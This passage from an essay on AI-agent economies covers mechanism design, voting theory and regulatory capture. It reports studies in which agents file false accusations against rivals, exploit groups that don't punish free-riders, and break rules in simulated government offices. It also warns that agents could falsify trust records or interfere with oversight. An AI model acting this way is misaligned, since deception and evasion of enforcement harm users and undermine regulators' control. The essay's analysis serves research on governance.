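One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players can remove the incentive to defect by agreeing to a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0, so cooperation is the best choice whatever the other player does.

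A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. It might promise to cooperate on behalf of both players if both let it decide for them, and to defect on behalf of a player if only that player does. Repetition and reputation work more slowly, by giving players a reason to care how others will treat them later.

In this table, 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the calculated result if users keep switching to the models that earn more.

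| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation with changing partners | 23–32% | not calculated |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each type of mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium, given enough future rounds and, for reputation, a detailed enough history. The large differences in the first column therefore come from how the models played. The models had particular trouble with reputation, and cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. A designer choosing between mechanisms that seem equally good in theory would do well to pick one that makes the right choice obvious in a single round.

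The last column supports the earlier point about choosing agents instead of changing them. Competition drives out the few cooperative models when there is no mechanism, but it drives out the models that fail to cooperate when there are contracts, mediators or repetition.

Tewolde and colleagues warn that such cooperation can amount to collusion. For instance, the two Cournot firms could use the same kind of contract to enforce an agreement to divide the market.

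### When more information makes a market worse

A designer can also change what agents know. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in double auctions, where buyers and sellers submit prices at the same time. Each auction had three buyers and three sellers, each trading up to one unit. The software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. If a pair's bid was at least as high as the asking price, they traded at the price halfway between the two.

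With coarse information, agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and how the sellers ranked by cost. With full information, they knew every exact value and cost. These are the percentages of the possible gains from trade that some of the models achieved:

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
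| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and a seller can supply it for 40. If they know little about each other, the buyer might bid 80 and the seller ask 60, so they trade at 70. If each knows the other's figure, the seller might ask 90 and the buyer bid 50, so they don't trade and lose the gain of 60. Erdogan and colleagues found this pattern. With full information, sellers in every model asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers in all but one model bid further below their values. The auction still paired the right buyers and sellers, but their prices were too far apart for a trade.

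More information did help with harder problems. In another setting, two agents bargained over bundles of goods. With two goods, exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten goods, which allowed far more possible trades, exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models.

The effect of sharing information also depends on who receives it. Full disclosure had hurt direct negotiation, but in the same markets, full information led to nearly the best possible result when a mediator proposed trades to maximise the total gain. Unlike Myerson's mediator, this one didn't have to get the agents to reveal their values, because the researchers supplied them.

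Publishing more true information is therefore not always better. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) similarly reports that changing the rules of exchange, while holding values, costs and instructions fixed, changed how the simulated economy performed.

### Letting agents reach the rules

In the four main experiments, researchers fixed the objective, and the agents couldn't change the rules or the programs that enforced them. The agents in CoopEval did, however, propose their own contracts and mediators and vote on which to use. Other experiments from 2026 relax some of these conditions.

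In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write the laws of a shared fishery. An agent wrote each law as a short program, software tested it, and the group voted on it. Laws that passed took effect automatically. When there were enough fish for everyone, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving was 52.5% without lawmaking and 75% with it. This difference could be due to chance after a correction for the number of comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed all five, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5% with lawmaking.

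The agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest, then voted the proposal down. Their votes depended heavily on how the ballot presented the removal. Rehm varied when one such law would remove a member. Voters approved the law 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be removed at once, and 55% when the removal would come only in a later crisis. Showing them the full program didn't close the gap. Agents that can vote on their own rules may therefore approve rules whose consequences they would reject if spelled out.

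Agents may also avoid rules when they can choose which group to join. According to *PAVE* (2026), Piedrahita and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models, given a choice between a group that punished free-riders and one that didn't, systematically chose the group without punishment and exploited it. The older GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) made enforcement depend on agents' reports about one another. In their simplest version, the platform removed any agent that another agent accused of breaking the rules. Half the agents were models the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to reporting. In simulations of social media marketing and competing chatbots, these agents filed false reports against their competitors, and the platform removed honest agents nearly as fast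 as dishonest ones. In a fishing simulation, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations, perhaps because removing an agent that overfished left more fish for the others.

Checking each report before acting on it helped in all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. The most dependable design also gave less weight to agents with a record of false reports, and penalised each new false report more heavily than the last. It came first or second in 11 of the 12. So enforcement that agents can influence can still work, but the designer has to expect agents to use it against one another.

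S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, put agents in charge of simulated government offices. The amount of rule-breaking often depended heavily on the structure of the government. With GPT-5 mini, 30% of runs included serious rule-breaking under one structure and 87.5% did under another. But one small Qwen model broke the rules in every run under all three structures. The study is small and relies on another language model to identify violations, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

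A company might get a regulator to change the rules in its favor, without breaking any, by releasing a model that nobody ends up using. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, used records of language models bargaining, negotiating and persuading to calculate how a regulator should respond to new models. In one example, Alice and Bob expect payoffs of 0.49 and 0.50 under the fairest available rules. Alice then releases a new model that would make those rules less fair if she used it. The regulator switches to other rules, under which neither side wants to use the new model. Alice now expects 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

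Shapira and colleagues made more than 50,000 comparisons of markets before and after a release. Among the releases that helped one side and hurt the other, up to about three in ten worked this way. Allowing the regulator to ban one model made the problem more common, raising the rate from 25% to 40.6% in bargaining with a regulator that wanted fairness. These figures were calculated from recorded games in which no company planned a release.

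The results also depended on the goal the researchers gave the regulator. New models often improved outcomes when that goal was the highest total payoff, but often made them worse when it was fairness.

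## Whose objective should the rules serve?

Shapira and colleagues could give their regulator one goal, then another, and report both results, but a government has to act on one.

Mechanism design takes a social choice function as given and works out whether any rules can achieve it, so it can't choose the objective. It can rule out some goals as unachievable, as Maskin did with monotonicity, but many achievable goals remain and they conflict. Maskin's energy authority wanted a fuel that both consumers ranked first or second. If it had wanted only to spare both of them their last choice, it could have supplied coal in both states without consulting anyone. The theory gives no reason to prefer either goal. So before anyone can treat society-level alignment as a mechanism design problem, someone has to choose the objective, and people disagree about what it should be.

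### When majorities go in circles

Suppose a country is choosing between three rules for its agent economy. It could tax what agents earn and share the money among all citizens, cap the share of a market that one company's agents may hold, or leave the economy alone. Three groups of equal size rank these options:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers whose jobs agents may take | tax | cap | leave alone |
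| Small businesses | cap | leave alone | tax |
| Savers with shares in large AI companies | leave alone | tax | cap |

Workers and savers prefer the tax to the cap, workers and small businesses prefer the cap to leaving the economy alone, and small businesses and savers prefer leaving it alone to the tax. Every option therefore loses to another by two groups to one. If the country votes on two options at a time, whoever sets the order decides the result, because the option introduced last wins. For example, if the first vote is between the tax and the cap, the tax wins and then loses to leaving the economy alone.

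A more sophisticated voting method doesn't remove the difficulty. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 ballots, shown here with the three rules as the options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | tax | cap | leave alone |
| 4 | tax | leave alone | cap |
| 9 | cap | leave alone | tax |
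| 4 | leave alone | tax | cap |
| 2 | leave alone | cap | tax |

Three respectable voting methods produce three different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Leaving the economy alone wins with 25 points, against 24 for the cap and 20 for the tax. Instant runoff eliminates leaving the economy alone, because it has the fewest first places, and passes its six ballots to the voters' next choices. The tax then beats the cap by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. The majorities form a cycle, so the method ignores the narrowest one, the tax's win over the cap, and the cap wins.

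In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are at least three options, only a dictatorship can turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for society while meeting two conditions. A dictatorship here is a method by which society always adopts one particular person's preferences. The first condition is that if everyone prefers one option to another, society does too. The second is that society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

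Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson, which is to relax the last condition and let other options influence how society ranks a pair. But the outcome can then depend on whether a losing option is on the ballot. In the example, the tax came last under the Borda count, yet without it the cap beats leaving the economy alone by 13 votes to 10. People who want no regulation therefore have a reason to keep a hopeless tax proposal on the ballot.

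Arrow's theorem shows that no acceptable method works for every set of preferences, so the choice of method can decide who wins. It doesn't rule out sensible choices by a society, since many sets of preferences contain no cycle, and the three methods often agree on those.

Voters may also lie. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences under every method that picks one winner, gives at least three options some chance of winning, and isn't a dictatorship. The nine voters who prefer the cap, then leaving the economy alone, then the tax can gain this way. If two of them pretend that leaving it alone is their last choice, the Borda totals become 24 for the cap, 23 for leaving it alone and 22 for the tax, and the cap wins. A designer who asks people to vote on the objective therefore faces much the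 same problem as the energy authority that asked Alice and Bob which state they were in.

### What a bid measures

The second-price auction escapes the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because it uses payments and assumes that bidders care only about what they win and what they pay. However, an auction gives an item to the person willing to pay the most for it, who may not be the person who needs it most. A designer who used prices instead of voting therefore might not learn what people want most.

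Suppose Grace and Hassan are bidding for the last available hour with a legal-advice agent. Grace wants help with a holiday booking, and Hassan is trying to stop an eviction. Grace has 6,000 in savings and would spend 1% of it, or 60. Hassan has 500 and would spend 10% of it, or 50. Grace wins the auction and pays 50, the amount Hassan bid. Economists would call this efficient because the hour went to the person willing to pay the most.

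If Grace and Hassan swapped savings and each still spent the same share, Grace would bid 5 and Hassan would bid 600. The efficient outcome would then be for Hassan to get the hour, even though neither person's need had changed. Which outcome is efficient therefore depends on who had the money to begin with.

An economist could answer that the auction should allocate the hour and the government should help Hassan through the tax system. That is often good advice, because people can exaggerate their needs when officials hand out goods according to need. But the government has to actually make the transfer, and the workers, businesses and savers disagree about how large it should be. The equal token budgets that Tomašev and colleagues propose would stop Grace's savings from determining who gets the hour. They would also commit the designer to a particular view of fairness, and Hassan could object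 that someone facing eviction should get more tokens.

### Objectives hidden in the design

Hitzig (2019) argues in *The normative gap* that a mechanism designed by experts can put into practice an elaborate ideal theory of justice that policymakers did not choose. The design's objective then differs from the policymakers' goals, which is the gap in the title. Hitzig warns that people affected by the policy may find it harder to challenge on moral grounds, which would make mechanism design a "technology of depoliticization."

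Viljoen, Goldenfein and McGuigan (2021), in *Design choices*, worry more about designers who know exactly what they want. Economists have justified mechanism design as a way to raise social welfare while leaving people free to choose. Viljoen and colleagues argue that online platforms invoke this justification but use the methods for their own benefit. For example, ride-hailing companies can't give direct orders to drivers they classify as independent contractors, so they steer drivers by controlling what the drivers see and what each trip pays.

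Viljoen and colleagues also use Google's advertising auctions as an example, citing evidence that buyers in most of them pay the reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. This suggests that Google has learned to set the reserve between the two highest bids. In the painting auction, a reserve of 95 would make Carol pay 95 instead of 60. Bidding 100 would still be her best choice in that auction. But if the auctioneer had worked out the reserve from her bids in earlier auctions, she would have had a reason to bid less in those.

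An auction that raises the auctioneer's revenue has achieved the auctioneer's objective, so none of this reveals a mistake in the theory. The evidence counts against the assumption that the designer wants what is best for everyone. That assumption would matter a great deal in an agent economy, where the companies running the marketplaces would write many of the rules.

### How Boston lost a priority it thought it had

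Hitzig's main case is Boston, where economists helped redesign the system that assigns children to state schools. One episode there is a good test of the argument, because in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston*, Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2013) reran the assignments under different rules.

In 1999, Boston stopped using race and ethnicity to place students. Some residents wanted children to go to school near home, while others wanted families to be able to choose schools across the city. The school committee compromised. Children who lived in a school's "walk zone" would get priority for half its seats, and the other half would be open to everyone on equal terms. Lottery numbers would break ties.

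A child from the walk zone could take either kind of seat, so the software had to fill the seats in some order. Dur and colleagues show why the order matters using the example of a school with 100 seats, 100 applicants from its walk zone and 100 from elsewhere. If the software fills the walk-zone seats first, the 50 local children with the best lottery numbers take them. The other 50 local children, who have worse numbers, then compete for the open seats against all 100 children from elsewhere and get hardly any. The school ends up with about 50 local children, the same as in a lottery with no priority.

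Filling the open seats first changes the result, even though both procedures give local children priority at exactly half the seats. Local children win about 25 of the open seats in a fair lottery and then take all 50 walk-zone seats, so they end up with about 75 in total.

Boston used a slight variation on filling the walk-zone seats first. These are the shares of applicants to the earliest kindergarten year who would have got a place in a walk-zone school, based on applications from 2009 to 2012:

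| Rule | Placed in a walk-zone school |
|---|---|
| No priority at any seat | 46.2% |
| Priority at half the seats, walk-zone seats filled first | 46.6% |
| Boston's actual procedure | 47.2% |
| Priority at half, with half the walk-zone seats filled before the open seats and half after | 50.7% |
| Priority at half, open seats filled first | 54.8% |
| Priority at every seat | 57.4% |

Removing the priority would have changed the school assignment of only 3% of these applicants, so Boston's compromise had given the supporters of neighbourhood schools almost nothing.

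The mechanism was incentive compatible but still failed to carry out the objective that the committee had voted for. Families did best by ranking schools by their true preferences, and were told so on the application form. Efficiency couldn't have settled which order to use either. Dur and colleagues found that changing the order mainly affected which children got their first choice, their second choice and so on, with almost no effect on how many did.

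The order became a political issue after Mayor Thomas Menino called in 2012 for more children to attend schools near home. Two of the economists explained their findings to school officials, who recommended filling half the walk-zone seats before the open ones and half after. Supporters of neighbourhood schools argued that the old order had shut hundreds of children out of local schools. The Metropolitan Area Planning Council wanted to keep that order, arguing that more help for local applicants would hurt Black and Hispanic students, who relied more on schools outside their own walk zones. In March 2013, Boston abolished the walk-zone priority for elementary and middle schools. *Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the study, attributes the decision to the new openness about how the priority had worked.

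This episode supports Hitzig's claim that a design can depart from policymakers' goals, although the cause was an overlooked detail and not a theory of justice. The evidence on depoliticisation is mixed. Schools remained a fierce political issue throughout, and economists gave both sides something definite to argue about. But the people arguing had not known what the rules did. A few supporters of neighbourhood schools suspected that something was wrong, but only researchers with the applicants' data found the cause. In an agent economy, such mistakes could occur in many more places. Even a small governance graph has many settings, and each could shift burdens from one group to another.

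Dur and colleagues showed how to achieve a given policy. They acknowledge that they did not consider whether walk-zone priority should exist.

### Aims that most people share

One answer to the objection is to start with narrower aims. People who disagree about taxing agents can agree that agents shouldn't defraud customers or form cartels. If everyone prefers a market without fraud, Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent them from choosing one, and a regulator can start on that aim while elected politicians debate the rest. Most successful mechanism design has had narrow aims. The economists who redesigned the doctors' clearinghouse didn't need a theory of the good society, and the designer of a governance graph that only had to stop firms dividing a market wouldn't need one either.

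Even when people agree on the aim, they still have many decisions to make about how to pursue it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sellers in a market are dishonest. A sensitive alarm catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 90 honest sellers, while a less sensitive one catches 50 and wrongly flags 5. Buyers may well want the first alarm and honest sellers the second, even though all of them oppose fraud. People can also dispute what counts as a cartel, since competing firms specialise to some extent too.

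Narrow aims also cover only part of society-level alignment. An economy could be free of fraud and cartels while most of its income went to the owners of a few AI companies, or while people gradually lost their influence over government. The three groups would disagree about whether this concentration of income was a problem. A regulator can reasonably leave such questions to others, but it can then claim only to have made a market safer, not to have aligned a society.

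### Fair ways to choose

People who can't agree on an objective may still agree on a fair way to choose one. Conitzer and colleagues want AI developers to use social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences or judgements. Developers already combine preferences when they train a language model on people's ratings of its answers. Even when the raters disagree, the standard method fits a single scoring system to all their ratings. This is in effect a voting rule, and few people have examined it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, describes alignment as partly about finding fair principles for including people's different values.

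Social choice theory can help rule out bad voting methods, though it can't identify a perfect one. One test is whether adding a near-copy of an option changes the result. Suppose 52 of 100 voters want a cap on market share, 48 want no cap, and the option with the most first-place votes wins. If the ballot lists both a 20% cap and a 25% cap, the supporters of a cap may split 26 to 26, and the no-cap option wins with 48 votes. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the Borda count, which some standard training methods implicitly use, does badly on this test. This weakness would be serious in any vote where AI could write thousands of slightly different proposals.

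Conitzer and colleagues note that if a rule takes the median of the numbers people propose, nobody can gain by lying, provided all they want is a result close to their ideal. Suppose three people's ideal tax rates are 3%, 6% and 6%. If the rule took the average, which is 5%, the person who wants 3% could say 0% and bring the result down to 4%. The median is 6% whether that person lies or not. A designer could therefore let people vote on the size of a tax or a fine in this way. It wouldn't help with the choice between a tax, a cap and no rule, because the groups' preferences don't fit along a single scale.

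Someone also has to choose the procedure, and the 23 ballots show how much can depend on that choice. This is less of a problem than it may seem, because people often accept a procedure before they know which decisions it will produce, and they may expect to win some and lose others. Deciding who should take part is harder. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a representative panel could stand in for everyone an AI system affects, and that others might have to speak for small children and animals. An agent economy would affect people in many countries, including some whose governments had no part in writing its rules, and treating all voters equally would not help people who have no vote.

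### More than one set of rules

Perhaps a society doesn't need a single objective. Conitzer and colleagues compare choosing an objective to a group deciding where to have dinner. If the diners disagree strongly, they can split up and go to different restaurants. Similarly, communities could build AI systems based on their own members' values, and a group that felt badly served could leave and build another.

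Agent marketplaces could work the same way. One might give everyone equal budgets, another might sell to the highest bidder, and users could join whichever they preferred. Each group would get closer to what it wanted than under any compromise. Competition would also put some pressure on a marketplace that quietly served its owner, if users could tell what it was doing and had another marketplace to join.

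Letting people choose among marketplaces works best when a marketplace's rules affect only the people who choose it. Sellers in a cartel would join a marketplace that allowed cartels, but their customers might have nowhere else to buy. A tax to support displaced workers would raise little if the companies that owed it could move their agents elsewhere. Agents might also choose the marketplace with the loosest rules, like the reasoning models that avoided groups with punishment.

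Conitzer and colleagues add that separate AI systems may still have to deal with one another, and could conflict if their goals differ. They would prefer to avoid building systems with competing goals if possible, or at least to make conflict less likely. Some decisions also have to apply to everyone. For example, a cap on one company's share of the whole economy can't apply only in the marketplaces that voted for it. Competition therefore reduces the number of objectives people must agree on, but they still need to agree on the rules between marketplaces.

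### Learning the objective from votes

Researchers have also tried using AI to search for rules that people will vote for. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and describes an earlier system, the AI Economist, whose results show why this approach might be useful. Its developers told it to find taxes that would maximise the product of productivity and equality in a simulated economy. In the original study, it chose marginal tax rates above 50% at every income level, with the highest rates, up to 80%, for people with lower incomes. Few voters would accept such taxes, even if the objective seemed sensible.

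*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) replaced the formula with votes. People played an investment game in groups of four. In each round, the players received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. In the unequal versions, one player received 10 coins and the other three received fewer.

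Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and the three poorer players put in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2. Here is how three familiar principles would divide it:

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

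Each of these rules has drawbacks. Splitting the returns equally rewards players who contribute nothing, and contributions fell over time under this rule. Paying players according to how many coins they contribute encourages investment but preserves the original inequality. Paying them according to the fraction of their own coins they contribute helps the poorer players, but it gives the richer player less reason to invest, which leaves less for everyone.

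Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing and voting, then trained neural networks to imitate them. An AI system learned to design a rule that won as many of these simulated players' votes as possible. New human players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final game. The researchers used the results to improve the simulated players.

The AI's rule won 66.2% of the vote against equal shares, 60.8% against payment by coins contributed and 54.5% against payment by the fraction contributed. In the most unequal games, it had no reliable lead over payment by fraction. Like that rule, it paid people largely according to the fraction they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half their coins. It also won 63.3% of votes against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they received.

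In one comparison, the researchers trained another AI designer on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings. Its rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who could outvote the richer one. The richer player soon stopped contributing and the group earned less. 57.2% of people preferred the rule based on human behaviour, so a majority did not simply vote for the rule that gave it the largest share.

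The voting was unusually well protected against the problems that Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite identified. Each ballot had only two options, and the chance of playing under a rule again equalled its share of the vote, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less. When Koster and colleagues simulated votes among a family of rules, no other rule could beat payment by the fraction contributed, so cycles didn't prevent a winner in this game. But someone still had to decide which two rules to put on each ballot.

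A later method, described by Tacchetti and colleagues, partly removes that influence. The AI starts with a random rule, and people vote between two games played under it. The AI then trains simulated players on those people's choices, designs a better rule and repeats the process with new people. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong alternatives that people had designed. Researchers no longer had to propose rival rules, but they still chose the game, the voters and the method for combining votes.

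Votes can't settle those choices. Koster and colleagues recruited people in Britain and the United States through online work platforms and used majority rule. They acknowledge that a majority could use their method to override a minority, and suggest adding protections like those in many countries' laws. But someone would have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly. The players could also judge a rule after ten rounds, whereas voters might need years to learn how a cap on AI companies had affected wages or prices.

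Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and would let elected representatives decide whether to adopt a rule. Tacchetti and colleagues add that learning from votes omits much of democracy, including deliberation and political leadership. They also warn that the method has no guaranteed protection against manipulation. People who know that an AI system is learning from their behaviour may act differently to influence the rule it designs. A company that ran thousands of agents in the market could do the same on a much larger scale.

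## Can capable agents change the rules that govern them?

Even a society that agreed on an objective would need the participants to leave the rules alone. Mechanism design usually assumes they will. This assumption is reasonable for Carol, who was buying one painting. But a company whose agents trade all day under the same rules could profit for years from changing them slightly.

Participants can escape a rule in three ways. They can exploit the measure it relies on, so that they seem to comply. They can influence the people or programs that write and apply it. Or they can move their activity somewhere the rule doesn't cover.

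A theorist might reply that the designer should include lobbying and evasion as moves in a larger game. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) partly does this. In its framework, an agent's actions can change the permissions and rewards it faces later, and the designer uses that prospect as an incentive. But those changes follow the designer's own plan, which doesn't include moves such as an agent's owner persuading a legislature to scrap it.

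### The price of a weaker rule

Suppose a violation gains an agent 10, inspectors detect a quarter of violations, and the sanction is 50. The average penalty is then 12.5, which deters the agent. Now suppose the agent can spend 2 to cut its chance of detection to 10%. The average penalty falls to 5, and the violation becomes profitable.

The agent could also try to weaken detection for everyone, perhaps by lobbying for a smaller inspection budget. Suppose this costs 1,000 and also cuts the chance of detection to 10%.

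| | Average penalty | Cost to each agent | Net gain from violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule works as designed | 12.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Agent hides its own violation | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| One agent pays to weaken detection for all | 5 | 1,000 | −995 |
| 1,000 agents share that cost | 5 | 1 | 4 |

No single agent would pay for the weaker rule alone, but a large enough group would. Agents do better by sharing the cost than by complying once more than 200 take part, and better than by hiding violations separately once more than 500 do.

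An agent in the group that let the other 999 pay would net about 5 instead of 4, but if every agent did this, nobody would pay. The rule therefore survives partly because its opponents find it hard to organise. The deterrence condition doesn't account for this difficulty, so a designer who checked only the size of the sanction could overlook it.

### Gaming the measure

Banks have long been able to influence the rules that govern them. Regulators require them to hold capital in proportion to the riskiness of their assets, and allow some banks to estimate that risk with their own models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes how banks chose assumptions that made their assets look safer. Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets. If the regulators' standard formula gives a figure of 100 million for those assets and the bank's own model gives 50 million,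 the bank can cut its capital requirement from 10 million to 5 million by using its own model.

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, responded by setting a floor on a bank's own figure at 72.5% of the standard one, so this bank would have to hold at least 7.25 million. It can still gain from an optimistic model, but less. The floor helps because the bank controls only one of the two measures. A second measure could also have helped the governance graph. Firms that cut output together while still making both products would have looked competitive on its collusion score, but a check on prices might have exposed them.

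Agents may find weaknesses in a measure faster than regulators can fix them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can update an AI system in days, while new laws and routines take weeks, months or years. A measure that governments spent years negotiating could be out of date soon after they adopt it.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that agents might erase or falsify the records that others use to decide whom to trust. It cites a theoretical result by Pei (2025) that when members of a community can manipulate their own records, cooperation always breaks down if they are long-lived, but can sometimes survive if they stay for a moderate time. AI agents have no natural retirement age, so a designer might have to impose one. A sufficiently capable agent might also interfere with the systems people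 use to oversee it.

### Capturing the rule-maker

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests. Economists call this capture, meaning that a regulated party gains influence over the body that makes or enforces its rules. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

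Stigler's main example was the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share the cash with any newcomers it attracted. Stigler therefore expected industries with political power to seek barriers to entry. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

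Consumers put up with such rules because each loses too little to justify a campaign. The oil limits cost each American roughly $25 a year, while a refiner stood to gain enough to hire lobbyists. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited a load to 7,000 pounds if the lorry served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the country, limits were stricter where rail journeys were short, and looser where roads were good or farmers owned many lorries. These three factors explained about half the variation in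 limits for four-wheeled lorries. Stigler's tests on occupational licensing were less convincing, since over half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

The farmers show that an industry can lose ground to an organised opponent. Another ProMarket essay says Stigler overclaimed. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that rules can make people safer on balance and still favour large firms, which can more easily afford to comply.

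The milder version fits AI well. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes technology companies that promote their own internal practices as the industry standard, knowing that smaller or differently built competitors will struggle to meet it. A safety certificate for agents could work this way. It might keep some dangerous agents out of the market while protecting the company that helped write the test from competitors.

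Laffont and Tirole also show, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), that influence depends on what the regulated firm knows and the legislature doesn't, not only on who would pay most. Suppose an agency learns that a firm's costs are lower than the legislature believes. If the agency reports this, the legislature will cut the firm's prices. If it keeps quiet, the firm keeps the extra profit, which is larger the less the legislature knows, and can afford to reward the officials.

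Governments know relatively little about advanced AI. According to *An Economy of AI Agents*, public laboratories can't afford to reproduce the largest commercial models, and evaluating one properly requires access to its data and training procedures. Lawmakers drafted the European Union's AI Act before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act relies on industry to regulate itself in ways that can be poorly suited to agents.

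Agents could also influence the public directly. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models a procedure in which people decide together whether to authorise an agent. The procedure takes account of both how many people support the agent and how strongly, so a few rich backers can't get it authorised against broad opposition. But the agent can build up its own reputation, which people rely on when they decide. Ordinary public projects don't raise this problem because they can't act to influence their own approval. The paper leaves open how to protect the procedure against such manipulation.

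Elections only partly limit capture. Stigler thought voters would have rejected the oil limits in a direct and informed vote, but people mostly vote for representatives who decide many issues at once. Elections seldom settle how an agency words a safety certificate or where it sets an alarm threshold. Lobbyists can keep trying to influence those details long after most voters have stopped paying attention.

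### Would AI agents organise more cheaply than firms?

In the example, joining the group left each agent only 1 better off than hiding its own violation. If organising reduced each agent's payoff by more than 1, the group would not form. For human firms, the things that reduce the payoff include meetings, lawyers and the risk that someone will defect or talk to the authorities.

AI agents could avoid much of this. They can exchange messages in seconds, and copies of one model may reach the same conclusion without communicating. Software can also deal with free riders, for example through a contract that takes 1 from each agent only if all 1,000 sign. Contracts were the most effective mechanism in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues. If one company owns all 1,000 agents, they don't need to organise, because the company can pay the full 1,000 itself and collect the gains.

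Agents with different owners may find it harder to change the rules. In the fishing simulation by Rehm, three of the five agents could have outvoted the other two and kept the remaining fish for themselves. Of the 118 proposed laws that named the agents to be removed, 91 would have removed at least two, often including the proposer, and only one of those 91 passed. Agents who would have been removed voted in favour 6% of the time, and even those who would have stayed did so only 18% of the time. These agents were poor at forming a coalition even when its members stood to gain, though a simulated lake with five agents is weak evidence about a market with thousands.

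A group also needs someone to spend its money. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) studies whether language-model agents form such groups. It points out that growth makes a group more efficient but can make its leaders less accountable. For example, a leader who collected 1 unit from each of 1,000 agents could keep all 1,000 units.

Easier organisation could also help the many people who each lose a little from a rule. An assistant that noticed its user was losing $25 a year to an import limit could join millions of others in a campaign against the limit, taking almost none of the user's time. That would weaken the advantage Stigler attributed to small groups, but only if assistants put their users' interests ahead of those of the companies that supplied them.

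Agents that share an owner or run on common software will probably organise more easily than firms do. It is still unclear whether agents with competing owners will too.

### How traders remade Ethereum

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain, and Ethereum is one of the largest. Ethereum's rules are public, and software applies them automatically, as in a governance graph. But the rules let the participant who added the next batch of transactions, called a block, decide their order.

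That choice turned out to be valuable. Suppose a token costs 100 and each purchase pushes up the price. A bot detects that a customer is about to buy, so it buys first at 100. The customer then pays 102, and the bot sells its token for 102, gaining 2 at the customer's expense. Traders call this a sandwich attack, and it works only if the block's producer puts the three transactions in that order.

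*SoK* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026) traces the first warning to a Reddit post of August 2014, a year before Ethereum's launch. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin acknowledged the concern in a reply. Once trading took off, bots bid against one another for favourable positions, which raised fees for everyone. The practice also threatened the ledger itself, because block producers have a reason to rewrite the ledger's history if reordering an old block would earn more than the reward for producing a new one (*Blockchain Attacks and Defenses*, 2026).

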